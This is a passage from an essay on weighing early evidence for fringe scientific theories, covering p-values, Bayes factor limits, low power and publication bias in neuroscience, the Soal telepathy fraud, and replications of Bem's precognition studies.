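
In 1966 a scientist could have read new reports on three of these ideas: Garcia's rats, the robins in magnetic coils, and RNA injections in flatworms. By simple measures, memory transfer might have looked the most promising. Dozens of laboratories said they could train flatworms, several had reported a transfer, and researchers had proposed RNA as the molecule that carried the memory. Only one laboratory had found evidence of a magnetic sense, after a long history of failures, and it had no mechanism to explain the result. Garcia's experiments were carefully controlled, but journals kept rejecting his papers.

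The differences became clearer as researchers ran more experiments.

| Idea | Independent repeats | Result of stricter tests | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prions | Many | Mice without the gene did not get the disease | Misfolded protein converts normal protein |
| Delayed taste aversion | Many, in several species | Held up with new cues and with a beneficial injection | Partly understood |
| Magnetic sense in birds | Many, after early failures | Clearer without sunlight or radio noise | Still uncertain |
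| Memory transfer in the 1960s | Mixed | Careful repeats usually failed | RNA or peptides, neither confirmed |
| RNA transfer in sea slugs | None published | Not yet tried elsewhere | Changes to DNA marking, unconfirmed |
| New neurons in adult humans | Mixed, recently more positive | Dividing cells found in 2025 | Well understood in rodents |
| Infection in Alzheimer's disease | Several for vaccines | Antiviral drug did not help | Several proposed |

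The successful effects survived as controls improved, and they changed in ways that their theories predicted. Removing one gene protected mice from scrapie, and robins changed direction when experimenters shifted magnetic north. In memory transfer, however, one of the successful replications found a much smaller effect than the original, and Byrne's team found none even with the original researchers' help.

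A proposed mechanism was by itself a poor guide to whether an idea would hold up, since memory transfer had at least two and failed, while the magnetic sense had none and was confirmed. A mechanism was much more informative when researchers could interfere with it and predict what would happen. Ungar and the flatworm researchers tried this with enzymes, but their results pointed to different molecules.

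Supporters of both memory transfer and the magnetic sense had to explain failed experiments. Other researchers could use Keeton's explanation to predict when to expect an effect. Supporters of memory transfer offered explanations such as differences in dose or in how laboratories purified the extracts, but nobody turned them into a procedure that worked reliably. These contrasts are easier to see now that we know the outcomes, and there are too few cases to show how well they would predict whether a new theory will succeed.

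The sea slug experiment showed a large effect and a mechanism that the team could block, but no independent laboratory has repeated it. Another laboratory could do so with larger groups and add donors that receive the shocks along with a drug that prevents them from forming a lasting memory. RNA from these donors should do little if the RNA transfers memory, but should still sensitize the recipients if it carries a stress signal.

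## How much one positive experiment can show

When a fringe theory gets its first positive result, nobody has had time to repeat the experiment, so readers have to judge the result on its own. The paper usually reports a p-value, and a small one is much weaker evidence than most people think, even if the researchers made no mistakes.

### What a p-value measures

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect. Suppose a laboratory injects some animals with RNA from trained donors and others with RNA from untrained donors, and the two groups then behave differently, with p = 0.03. If the source of the RNA had no effect, about 3% of such experiments would still produce a difference at least this large. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

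A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect, so it doesn't measure how probable that assumption is. People often take p = 0.03 to mean that there is a 3% chance that the result is a fluke and a 97% chance that the effect is real. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calls such readings "disastrously wrong". For example, if researchers compare a dummy pill with a homeopathic pill, and neither contains an active ingredient, about 5% of their trials will be significant at p < 0.05, and all of those results will be false positives.

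### How often a significant result is real

The positive predictive value, or the share of significant findings that reflect real effects, also depends on the prior and on statistical power. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, a review of preclinical neuroscience, gives the formula:

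positive predictive value = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

Here R is the prior odds that the effect is real and α is the significance threshold, usually 0.05.

| Prior probability | Power 80% | Power 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.4% |

By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio equal to the study's power divided by α. With α at 0.05, that ratio is 16 at 80% power but only 4 at 20% power, so a positive result is less convincing when the study has low power. Because power can't exceed 100%, learning only that a result passed the 0.05 threshold can multiply the odds by at most 20, which would raise a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 2%.

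If a paper gives the exact p-value, a reader should use it. A result with p = 0.049 is weaker evidence than the average result with p below 0.05, because that group includes results with p = 0.0001. Colquhoun calculated the difference for an experiment with 16 subjects in each of two groups, a true effect of one standard deviation and 78% power. The likelihood ratio is 15.6 for any result with p at or below 0.05, but only 2.76 for a result with p exactly 0.05. It rises to about 15 at p = 0.01 and 100 at p = 0.001. If the prior probability of a real effect is 10%, a result at p = 0.05 has a 76% chance of being a false positive, and one at p = 0.001 still has an 8% chance.

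A p-value just under 0.05 can be evidence against a large effect. If the true effect is four times the standard error, most experiments will give a p-value far below 0.04. A value between 0.04 and 0.05 is then less likely than if there were no effect.

### The largest Bayes factor a p-value can support

Colquhoun's likelihood ratios assume a particular effect size, and in a 2019 reply to critics he acknowledged that his method was an arbitrary choice among many. Fringe theories rarely predict how large an effect should be. A theory that RNA carries memories might be compatible with a slight change in behaviour or a dramatic one. Statisticians can handle this with a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio that averages each hypothesis over the effect sizes it allows. The result depends on how one weights those sizes, but Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for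 Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, found an upper limit that holds for a wide range of weightings:

largest Bayes factor = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm.

The limit comes from comparing the distributions of p-values with and without a real effect. If there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the probability density is 1 everywhere. If there is an effect, small p-values are more common. Sellke and colleagues represented this with the curves ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and a lower ξ concentrates the p-values closer to zero. The height of a curve at the observed p-value is the Bayes factor in favour of that version of the effect. The height is greatest when ξ is −1/ln p, and substituting that value gives the formula above. At p = 0.05, the best ξ is about one third and the height is 2.46. Averaging over several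 curves can't give a larger Bayes factor than the best single curve.

| p-value | Largest Bayes factor | Highest posterior from a prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.25% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 0.005 | 14 | 1.4% | 7% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 5% | 2% |

The limit has several conditions:

- The p-value must be below 1/e, or about 0.37. Above that, the limit is simply 1.
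- The hypothesis under test must be precise, such as "the effect is zero". A very narrow range around zero also works, but "the effect is zero or negative" does not.
- The p-value must be valid, meaning that all values really are equally likely when there is no effect. Trying several analyses and reporting the best one breaks this condition.
- The alternative must not be tailored to the result. For normally distributed data, the limit closely matches the best that one can do with any weighting that peaks at zero and treats positive and negative effects alike.

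If a theory predicted the exact size of the effect in advance, the Bayes factor could exceed the limit, reaching about 7 at p = 0.05 and 28 at p = 0.01. This is why some of Colquhoun's ratios are above the limit. Few fringe theories in neuroscience make such exact predictions. For the rest, the limit is generous, because it uses whichever version of the effect fits the data best.

A significance test also only compares a real effect with chance, so even a tiny p-value in the sea slug experiment could not rule out a stress signal as the cause.

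### Working backwards to the prior

The last column of the table gives the break-even point for each p-value. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace such calculations to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed them more than 70 years ago. They rearrange Bayes' rule:

required prior odds = desired posterior odds / Bayes factor

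Good's example was extrasensory perception (ESP). Suppose someone correctly guesses *n* random digits from 0 to 9. Each correct guess has a probability of 1 with perfect ESP and 1/10 without it, so the likelihood ratio is 10ⁿ. After three correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds were below 1 in 1,000 should still think ESP less likely than not. After 20, a sceptic would need prior odds below 1 in 10²⁰ to still think so, assuming that cheating and other explanations are impossible.

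Matthews suggested using the same calculation for ordinary p-values, to find the prior probability needed to keep the chance of a false positive to 5%. Many people wrongly believe that p = 0.05 guarantees this. In Colquhoun's example, the prior would need to be 87% for p = 0.05, 55% for p = 0.01 and 16% for p = 0.001, so p = 0.05 is enough only if the effect was already very likely before the experiment.

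Under the Sellke limit, a result must have a p-value of about 0.00004 or less to raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to even odds.

If researchers work backwards and report the required prior as a condition, anyone who finds it too high can reject the conclusion. Some statisticians object that working backwards lets people choose whatever prior gives the conclusion they want. That objection would be fair if researchers presented the required prior as their own.

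Held and colleagues also discuss findings that come "out of the blue", with no relevant earlier evidence. The first step is to find how sceptical a prior would have to be to make the result unconvincing. If the result conflicts with that prior, the finding counts as credible on its own. Matthews's version requires a p-value of 0.013 or less, and Held's stricter version requires about 0.0056. Neither is strict enough for most fringe theories, because scientists usually have evidence against them. If a theory has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, a result at p = 0.0056 raises that probability to about 1% at most.

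### Statistical power in neuroscience

In 2013 a team led by Katherine Button examined 49 neuroscience meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and estimated that the median study had 21% power. If roughly 10% of the hypotheses tested are true, which is the base rate in psychology, only about a third of significant results from such studies would be real.

In *Power-up*, Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) reanalysed all 730 studies in those meta-analyses and found a similar median power of 23%. The median varied widely by type of research, from 11% for studies of candidate genes to 20% for treatment trials, 32% for brain imaging and 50% for psychology. Individual studies ranged from almost no power to nearly 100%. The overall median rose to 30% when Nord and colleagues excluded meta-analyses that found no overall effect, since a study can't have much power to detect an effect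 that is close to zero.

These estimates treat the average effect in each meta-analysis as the true one. If journals mainly published the larger effects, the real power was lower. Szucs and Ioannidis instead calculated power for several possible effect sizes in cognitive neuroscience, and found median power of 11% for small effects, 40% for medium ones and 70% for large ones. *Low statistical power in biomedical science* reports median power from under 9% in Alzheimer's research to almost 30% in research on major depression.

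Recent work suggests that many effects in brain imaging are small. Noble, Shearer and colleagues (2026), in *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging*, analysed data from 52,979 people and corrected for the tendency of noisy measurements to inflate effects. In comparisons of psychological traits between people, more than 99% of the effects in a typical study were smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting even some of the strongest effects in individual brain areas would take more than 500 people. A small sample is not always a flaw, though, because studies that compare each person's brain activity during different tasks need far fewer people, and 25 can be enough for some of the strongest effects.

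Research on differences between people still falls short of these requirements. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies that linked brain measurements to psychological traits or symptoms. The median sample was 101 people, or 80 in studies that seem to have collected new data. About 83% of the studies with new data lacked adequate power to detect a correlation of 0.2, an optimistic size for this field. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error-Related Negativity*, a 2026 review of one EEG signal, finds that samples have grown steadily but are often still too small.

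### Why small studies exaggerate effects

A small study produces a noisy estimate, and only a large estimate can reach significance. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and a laboratory tests it on two groups of 20 animals. The groups must differ by at least 0.6 standard deviations for the result to be significant, so any significant result will overstate the effect at least threefold. The study has about 10% power, and around one in twenty of its significant results will show an effect in the wrong direction.

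A 2026 study, *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry*, demonstrates this by drawing small samples from a larger EEG dataset. In samples of 30 people, statistical power averaged about 10%. Of the brain measures that reached significance, 98.6% had effects more than five times as large as in the full dataset.

A large effect in a small study is therefore less impressive than it sounds. With seven animals in each group, as in the main sea slug comparison, a standard test finds a significant difference only if the group averages differ by about 1.2 standard deviations. Even if the slug result was not a fluke, the true effect could be smaller than reported, and another laboratory that based its sample size on the published figure might use too few slugs to detect it.

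### Flexible analysis and missing results

The calculations so far assume that researchers choose one analysis in advance and report the result whatever it is. Researchers who can choose among several analyses have more chances to get a significant result. If there is no effect, five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result, and 20 tests have a 64% chance. The chance rises more slowly with different analyses of the same data, because they overlap. If the false positive rate is 23%, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of at most about 4, even if the study was certain to detect a real effect.

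This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Wacker and colleagues describe EEG data for which hundreds of defensible analyses gave a significant effect in the predicted direction, and hundreds of others gave one in the opposite direction. Researchers can limit their freedom to choose among analyses by preregistering a study, which means recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. Only 5% of the 515 brain studies were preregistered. At least one association was significant in 97% of the studies without preregistration and 81% of those with it, but only 46% of the preregistered studies found a significant effect that the researchers had predicted.

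Flexibility affects the prior too, as Gelman argues in *Plausibility vs. probability, prior distributions, and the garden of forking paths*. If a laboratory would have welcomed an effect of RNA on any of 20 behaviours, the prior for an effect on the particular behaviour it finds should be much lower than the prior for an effect on at least one of the 20.

#### How false claims become accepted

Publication also filters which results readers see. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) cites an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials with positive results as positive. They published only 3 of the 24 trials with negative results as negative, and another 5 with a positive spin.

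The paper then models how such a filter affects a scientific community's beliefs. In the model, scientists test one claim repeatedly and publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after each publication, without allowing for the missing results, until they are sure enough to accept the claim as fact or discard it.

Suppose the claim is false, each test has a 5% false positive rate and 60% power, and journals publish every positive result but only one in ten negative ones. After 200 tests, we would expect 10 positive and 190 negative results, with all 10 positives and 19 of the negatives published. Readers multiply the odds by 12 for each positive result (0.6 / 0.05) and by 0.42 for each negative one (0.4 / 0.95), so the 29 papers raise the odds about 4,500 times. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 would now be 82% sure of a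 false claim, even though most of the published results were negative.

With these error rates and a high standard of proof, scientists in the model usually accept a false claim unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Demanding more evidence doesn't help if too few negative results are published, because each new paper tends to strengthen belief in the false claim. Flexible analysis makes scientists even more likely to accept it.

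Real scientists often know that negative results go unpublished, and they can lose interest in a claim before settling it. Journals may also be more likely to publish a negative result once most people believe a claim, because the result is then surprising. In the model, publishing more negative results about widely believed claims greatly reduces the number of false claims that become accepted. This may help less with early claims for a fringe theory, since few people are surprised when one fails a test.

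In the model, scientists nearly always come to accept a true claim unless they start out close to discarding it. By definition, they start out close to discarding a fringe theory, so one or two early false negatives could end research on a true one.

### Candidate genes for depression

Depression research shows how much work a field can build on small studies. From the 1990s, researchers looking for genes that affect the risk of depression tested candidates with a plausible role in the brain. A popular choice was the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that many antidepressants block. Many studies reported links between variants of such genes and depression, sometimes only in people who had lived through stressful events.

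In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues identified 18 candidate genes that had each been studied at least ten times in connection with depression. They tested these genes in samples of roughly 62,000 to 443,000 people, using preregistered analyses. They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants affected depression, alone or in combination with stress. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

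The candidate genes had a sensible mechanism and many positive papers behind them, so they were never a fringe idea, and most researchers would have given them a much higher prior than memory transfer. But if 1 in 100 candidates had a real effect, and studies had the 11% power that Nord and colleagues estimated for this type of research, only about 2% of significant findings would have been real. More small studies could do little to correct the record while journals favoured positive results and researchers could choose among many variants, measures of depression and kinds of stress.

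### The five-sigma rule

Particle physicists require much stronger evidence before they announce a discovery. By convention, the result must be at least five standard deviations (five sigma) from what they would expect without a new particle or effect, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0000003. By the Sellke formula, the Bayes factor could be as high as 80,000, enough to raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to almost 99%.

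Lyons (2013) gives several reasons for the five-sigma rule. Many three- and four-sigma effects have disappeared as physicists collected more data. Physicists also search for particles across a wide range of masses, which makes it more likely that a peak will appear somewhere by chance. The rule also partly reflects low priors, which Lyons calls a "subconscious Bayes' factor". But he thinks a single threshold is too crude, and tentatively suggests three sigma for a process that standard theory predicts, seven for a new family of particles and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light.

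Even a five-sigma result doesn't always favour the new theory. In one of Lyons's examples, the standard theory predicts 1 event and the new theory predicts 10. If physicists observe 10, the result is just over five sigma and strongly supports the new theory. With ten times as much data, the predictions become 10 and 100. If physicists then observe 31 events, the result is again just over five sigma from the standard prediction, but it is so far below 100 that the likelihood ratio favours the standard theory by more than 100 million to 1.

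The rule also allows for errors that physicists have underestimated. If most of the uncertainty comes from the equipment or the analysis and is twice as large as they thought, a five-sigma result is actually only a 2.5-sigma result, and the largest possible Bayes factor falls from about 80,000 to about 12.

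## When error or deception explains a striking result better

The five-sigma rule allows for errors somewhat larger than physicists expect, but a researcher who alters the records, or equipment that lets a subject see the answer, can produce a passing result however many sigmas the rule requires. The best-known analysis of this problem concerns telepathy experiments in Britain in the 1940s.

### Mrs Stewart's 9,410 correct guesses

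Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, asked Gloria Stewart to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. She would have been right 20% of the time by luck alone. According to the book that Soal and a colleague published in 1954, she was right in 9,410 of 37,100 attempts, or 25.4%.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes works through these figures in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. Random guessing would give about 37,100 × 0.2 = 7,420 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(37,100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 77. Stewart's score was 25.8 standard deviations higher. If telepathy made her right 25.4% of the time, that score would be about 10¹³⁶ times as probable as under chance. Jaynes put his prior odds for extrasensory perception at about 1 in 10¹⁰, so he would have been practically certain of telepathy if he had considered only telepathy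 and chance.

Jaynes still didn't believe in telepathy, because chance and telepathy are not the only possible explanations. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, Stewart might have used a small mirror, or the experimenters might have left out her bad days or invented the data. Jaynes calls all of these deception, even if unintentional, and assumes that they would be about as likely as telepathy to produce the score. The table uses his prior for telepathy and an illustrative prior of 1 in 1,000 for deception.

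| Explanation | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 99.9% | practically zero |
| Error or deception | 1 in 1,000 | 99.99999% |
| Telepathy | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |

The score rules out chance, so the probability assigned to chance shifts to deception and telepathy in proportion to their priors. Both become about 1,000 times more probable, which raises deception from 0.1% to near certainty but leaves telepathy extremely improbable. A score 50 standard deviations above chance would have led to the same posterior probabilities.

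Jaynes goes further and says that sensational data have the opposite of their intended effect. He cites Laplace's similar remark that people who recount miracles reduce belief in them. The calculation doesn't fully support this claim, because the data still raise the probability of telepathy. In this example, that probability would fall only if deception were more than 1,000 times as likely as telepathy to produce such a score.

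### What investigators found in Soal's records

Soal had seemed an unlikely person to fake telepathy. He had collected over 120,000 guesses in the 1930s without finding any evidence of it, and openly scorned an American researcher who claimed success. *S.G. Soal* (Scott, 1988) describes the precautions in his wartime experiments with another subject, Basil Shackleton. Witnesses attended, and after each session Soal's team copied the score sheets and posted the copies to a Cambridge philosopher.

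The case for Shackleton took more than thirty years to collapse. In 1956 Soal admitted he had lost the original records. Four years later he published an accusation he had suppressed by threatening to sue. A participant said she had seen him changing 1s into 4s and 5s. Scott and a colleague later found statistical traces of such changes in three of the 40 sessions, including the one where she had made the accusation. In 1978 Betty Markwick showed that Soal had reused sequences of target digits, and that extra digits inserted into them nearly always matched Shackleton's guesses.

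Nobody examined Stewart's records as closely until 2000, two years after Jaynes died. In the Psi Encyclopedia article *Samuel George Soal*, the psychical researcher Donald West reports Markwick's finding that most of Stewart's score sheets were altered copies. Some had crudely forged witness signatures. On the few surviving originals, some digits counted as hits differed from the rest in ink or alignment. West concludes that nobody can trust any of Soal's experiments with Stewart.

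Posting copies of the data to Cambridge protected it only from changes made after a session, but Soal apparently made his changes during the sessions. A reader who judged the risk of fraud from the published precautions would have greatly underestimated it.

### The limit that a hidden flaw sets

Jaynes's argument leads to a simple limit on any experiment. Let ε be the probability that, if the theory is false, a hidden flaw is present and produces the reported result. (This is not Lindley's ε, which was for hypotheses nobody has proposed.) If *q* is the probability that chance would produce the result in an experiment without the flaw, then:

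P(result | theory false) = ε + (1 − ε) × q

A smaller p-value corresponds to a smaller *q*, but even if *q* is zero, the total is still ε. The probability of the result if the theory is true can't exceed 1, so:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / ε

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw, and a 1% chance that such a flaw would produce this particular result. Then ε, the probability of getting the result through a flaw, is 0.0001, and the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10,000. If the theory's prior is one in a million, its posterior is at most about 1%, however small the p-value is.

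| ε | Largest likelihood ratio | Highest posterior from a prior of 1 in 1,000 | Highest posterior from a prior of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 91% | 1% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows the same limit in cryptography. Encryption software needs large prime numbers, and it checks candidates with a test that a non-prime has at most a one-in-four chance of passing. Repeating the test 64 times should reduce the risk of accepting a non-prime to less than 1 in 10³⁸. But a cosmic ray can flip one bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 1 in 4 trillion for a computer running for a month without error correction. After about 21 repetitions, this fault is a bigger risk than an unlucky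 series of tests, so further repetitions barely help.

### Replications that share a flaw

How far replication can raise this limit depends on whether the laboratories could share a flaw. If three laboratories each have a 1% chance of a flaw that would produce the result, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three have one is one in a million, so the combined likelihood ratio could be as high as a million. But if there is a 1% chance that every laboratory has the same flaw, the combined ratio can't exceed 100.

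Each laboratory in the table is assumed to detect any real effect and to have an independent 5% chance of a false positive.

| Laboratories that all find the effect | Likelihood ratio with no shared flaw | With a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 400 | 80 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 99 |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 100 |

After the third laboratory, further replications of the same kind add almost no evidence. For example, a stress signal in the RNA could make ten exact repeats of the sea slug experiment all succeed. Repeated trials within one experiment can also share a cause. Jaynes concedes that he was naive to treat Stewart's guesses as independent, because an excess of hits in the first few hundred should already have suggested a systematic cause that would continue.

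Too much agreement can count against a hypothesis. Gunn and colleagues use a police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If the suspect initially has an even chance of being guilty, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. Further agreement lowers it, to about 59% with ten witnesses. Witnesses make so many mistakes that ten would hardly ever agree in a fair line-up, so their agreement points to bias.

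If nine low-powered experiments each have an even chance of detecting a real effect, at least eight will succeed only about 2% of the time. Readers of a paper that reports such a run should therefore suspect unreported failures or flexible analysis, even if they find the theory plausible.

### Parapsychology as a control group

We could estimate ε better if we knew how often scientists find convincing evidence for something that doesn't exist. In *Parapsychology*, Allan Crossman suggests looking at research on psychic abilities. In a drug trial, the placebo group shows how many patients would recover without the drug. Similarly, if psychic abilities don't exist, parapsychology shows how many positive results a field can produce without a real effect.

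In *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014), Scott Alexander argues that parapsychologists can produce experimental support for their claims about as easily as other scientists can. His main example is the work of the psychologist Daryl Bem, who in 2011 published nine experiments on precognition, or sensing the future. Eight had statistically significant main results. In the first experiment, people guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the side only after they had guessed. They were right 53.1% of the time when the picture was erotic (p = 0.01), but did no better than chance with other pictures.

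#### The dispute over Bem's Bayes factors

Researchers reanalysed Bem's data and reached very different Bayes factors. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues analysed each experiment separately and found none above about 6 in favour of precognition. Bem and two colleagues replied that this analysis gave too much weight to unrealistically large effects. Assuming smaller effects, they calculated a combined Bayes factor of more than 10,000. Jeffrey Rouder and Richard Morey also combined experiments, and got about 40 for emotional pictures that weren't erotic and less than 4 for erotic or neutral material.

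These analyses disagree about which effect sizes precognition should allow, but all of them compare precognition with chance, so none can rule out a flaw in the experiments. *Failing the Future*, a 2012 report of three failed attempts to repeat one of Bem's memory effects, mentions that he may have stopped collecting data once a result looked good. That could explain why his effects were larger in the experiments with fewer participants.

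*Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) then combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories. An earlier version, which Alexander discusses, gave a Bayes factor of several billion in favor of precognition. Wagenmakers had used prior odds of 10²⁰ to 1 against precognition, and Bem's team said the new evidence should reduce those odds to about 10¹¹ to 1.

Alexander objects to both sides. Another 90 experiments of the same kind would probably produce another Bayes factor of about a billion, but would be no better at showing whether the experiments share a flaw. On the other hand, if we knew that all the experiments were perfect, two such sets would still leave Wagenmakers at odds of about 100 to 1 against precognition. Alexander reasonably thinks nobody should start out that certain of anything.

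Bem's Bayes factor of a billion can be taken at face value only if the chance that the experiments share a flaw is well below one in a billion. If that chance is 1%, the 90 experiments multiply the odds by at most 100. Alexander also doubted that the experiments were as uniform as Bem's team claimed. One of the supposed exact replications dated from 2004, seven years before the original. He thought only seven of the 90 were both exact replications and peer-reviewed, and their results were split among large positive effects, large negative effects and effects near zero.

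#### Replications with stricter safeguards

Schwarzkopf (2014), in *We should have seen this coming*, notes that most attempts to replicate Bem's findings had failed, at least when sceptics ran them. Believers could blame the sceptics, so Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, had a panel of 15 people who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it approve their design in advance. Their Transparent Psi Project then repeated Bem's first experiment in several laboratories. The team preregistered the study, sent each result directly to a public external database, and brought in outside auditors. Participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time.

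Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, used the same procedures with 26,483 people in three studies. They also ran the experiment with a random number generator making the guesses, because any departure from 50% in those runs would reveal a fault in the equipment or analysis. The first study failed to find Bem's effect, but people seemed to be right slightly less often than chance. The second study tested for this below-chance result and found it, with 49.65% correct (p = 0.013). The third study, which was larger still, did not find it, with 50.07% correct.

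Walleczek and colleagues think the second result was more likely a false positive, or another problem with the method, than a psychic effect. By the Sellke formula, p = 0.013 corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 6.5, so even someone who ignored the third study should not have been convinced.

If precognition isn't real, believers assembled a Bayes factor in the billions without a real effect. That makes it hard to defend an ε (the probability that error or deception would produce such evidence if the theory were false) below 1% for a similar collection of studies on another fringe theory. 10% seems a more reasonable guess, which would limit the likelihood ratio to 10. A preregistered experiment whose data go straight to an outside database should have a much smaller ε, but we can't estimate how small from one example.

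### How parapsychologists reply

The control group argument can't refute parapsychology because it assumes that psychic effects aren't real. If some are real, some of the positive results are correct and can't be used to measure error. Readers of Crossman's essay also pointed out that some phenomena once considered part of parapsychology turned out to be real. But for a reader who already has good reasons to think psychic abilities very improbable, the positive results are mostly useful for measuring error.

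Commenters on Alexander's essay disagreed about whether the comparison is fair. One suggested that parapsychologists might be more careless or gullible than other scientists, so their error rate would overstate the rate in other fields. Alexander replied that he meant the control group as a metaphor. A defender of parapsychology cited a 2003 comparison of fringe and mainstream journals, in which the fringe research often met more standards of good science, such as reporting negative results. If that is right and psychic abilities don't exist, researchers in other fields should worry more about their own findings.

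Some researchers argue that the beliefs of experimenters and participants affect psychic performance. *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task*, a 2021 paper, points to hundreds of ordinary psychology studies in which people's expectations influenced the results. But expectations could produce a false effect by changing how an experimenter treats participants or records their answers. To support the psychic explanation, researchers would need to predict which experimenters will succeed and test the prediction under conditions that block these ordinary influences.

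Rabeyron (2020), in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, argues that results in psychic research create a paradox that casts doubt on whether the scientific method suits the field at all. A poor fit could explain failed replications, but it would also make successful ones weaker evidence, because a theory that allows both outcomes can't strongly predict either.

Other proponents accept the need for stricter tests. Duggan and Tressoldi (2018) report in *Predictive physiological anticipatory activity preceding seemingly unpredictable stimuli* that a new meta-analysis supports the claim that the body reacts to random events before they happen. They acknowledge that some of the studies it includes were not preregistered, and they recommend planning future meta-analyses in advance and using only preregistered studies.

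### The probability of this particular false report

Hume argued that testimony is rarely strong enough to establish a miracle, because people so often lie or make mistakes. Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, summarises the philosopher John Earman's reply that we need to know how likely the witness was to make this particular false report, not just how often the witness is wrong in general.

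Suppose one of a million lottery tickets wins, and a witness who is wrong 10% of the time says the winner was ticket 348,201. If the witness is equally likely to name any losing ticket by mistake, the chance of this report is 90% if the ticket won and about 1 in 10 million if it lost. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 9 million, which raises a prior of one in a million to a posterior of 90%. We can believe the witness even though errors are 100,000 times more common than wins for this ticket.

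Now suppose the witness owns the ticket, and there is a 1% chance that an owner would falsely claim the prize. The likelihood ratio is then at most 100, and the posterior is only about 1 in 10,000. Soal was like the ticket owner, because someone who fakes a telepathy experiment will fake evidence for telepathy. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the probability of fraud among a million possible results.

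Earman's point does help a theory that makes a specific prediction. In the magnetic coil experiment, for example, few faults in a cage would make robins turn with magnetic north. But a specific prediction gives less protection against bias when researchers know the prediction and judge the birds' direction by eye, so the person recording the direction shouldn't know where the coils have put north.

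Palonen uses a Bayesian model to argue that scientists should be more open to reports of rare events. In the model, many witnesses report common events and one reports a rare event. The many reports of common events suggest that rare events almost never happen, but also that witnesses almost never make mistakes. These two effects balance, so the probability that the rare event happened is about 50%. This assumes that people are equally likely to be wrong about common and rare events, which is doubtful in science, where journals and reporters favour surprising results.

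Palonen also says that a few known false reports make little difference, since three of them only reduce the probability to about 20%. But when there are many ordinary reports, the probability is approximately 1 / (number of false reports + 2), so 50 false reports would reduce it to about 2%. Even in Palonen's model, therefore, reports from a field with a long history of false alarms, such as parapsychology, are much less credible.

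### Strong evidence in daily life

Although errors limit evidence severely, we still learn surprising things all the time, as Mark Xu's 2021 essay *Strong Evidence is Common* points out. When Xu tells a stranger his name, the stranger believes him, even though perhaps one person in a million is called Mark Xu. If the stranger would then bet at 20 to 1 that the name is right, Xu's statement had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million.

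The limit allows this because ε is tiny. If 5% of people give a false name and choose it from a million possibilities, the chance that someone would falsely say "Mark Xu" is 1 in 20 million. Most people also have little to gain from lying about their name, and the stranger could ask to see a driving licence.

Xu's example shows that evidence can overcome a prior of one in a million, but a surprising experiment is not usually as convincing as someone telling you their name. Researchers who test a fringe theory are often hoping for one result, and many kinds of error can produce it.

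### Making a flaw less likely

Jaynes says that supporters of a surprising claim must reduce ε, the reader's total probability for deception, below the probability of the claim. If a theory has a prior of one in a million, ε must be below about one in a million. The following invented example shows how different safeguards reduce different parts of ε.

| Safeguards | Flexible analysis | Flawed procedure | Altered data | Total ε | Largest likelihood ratio |
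|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 8 |
| Preregistration | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 38 |
| Also outside data custody | 0.1% | 2% | 0.05% | 2.15% | 47 |
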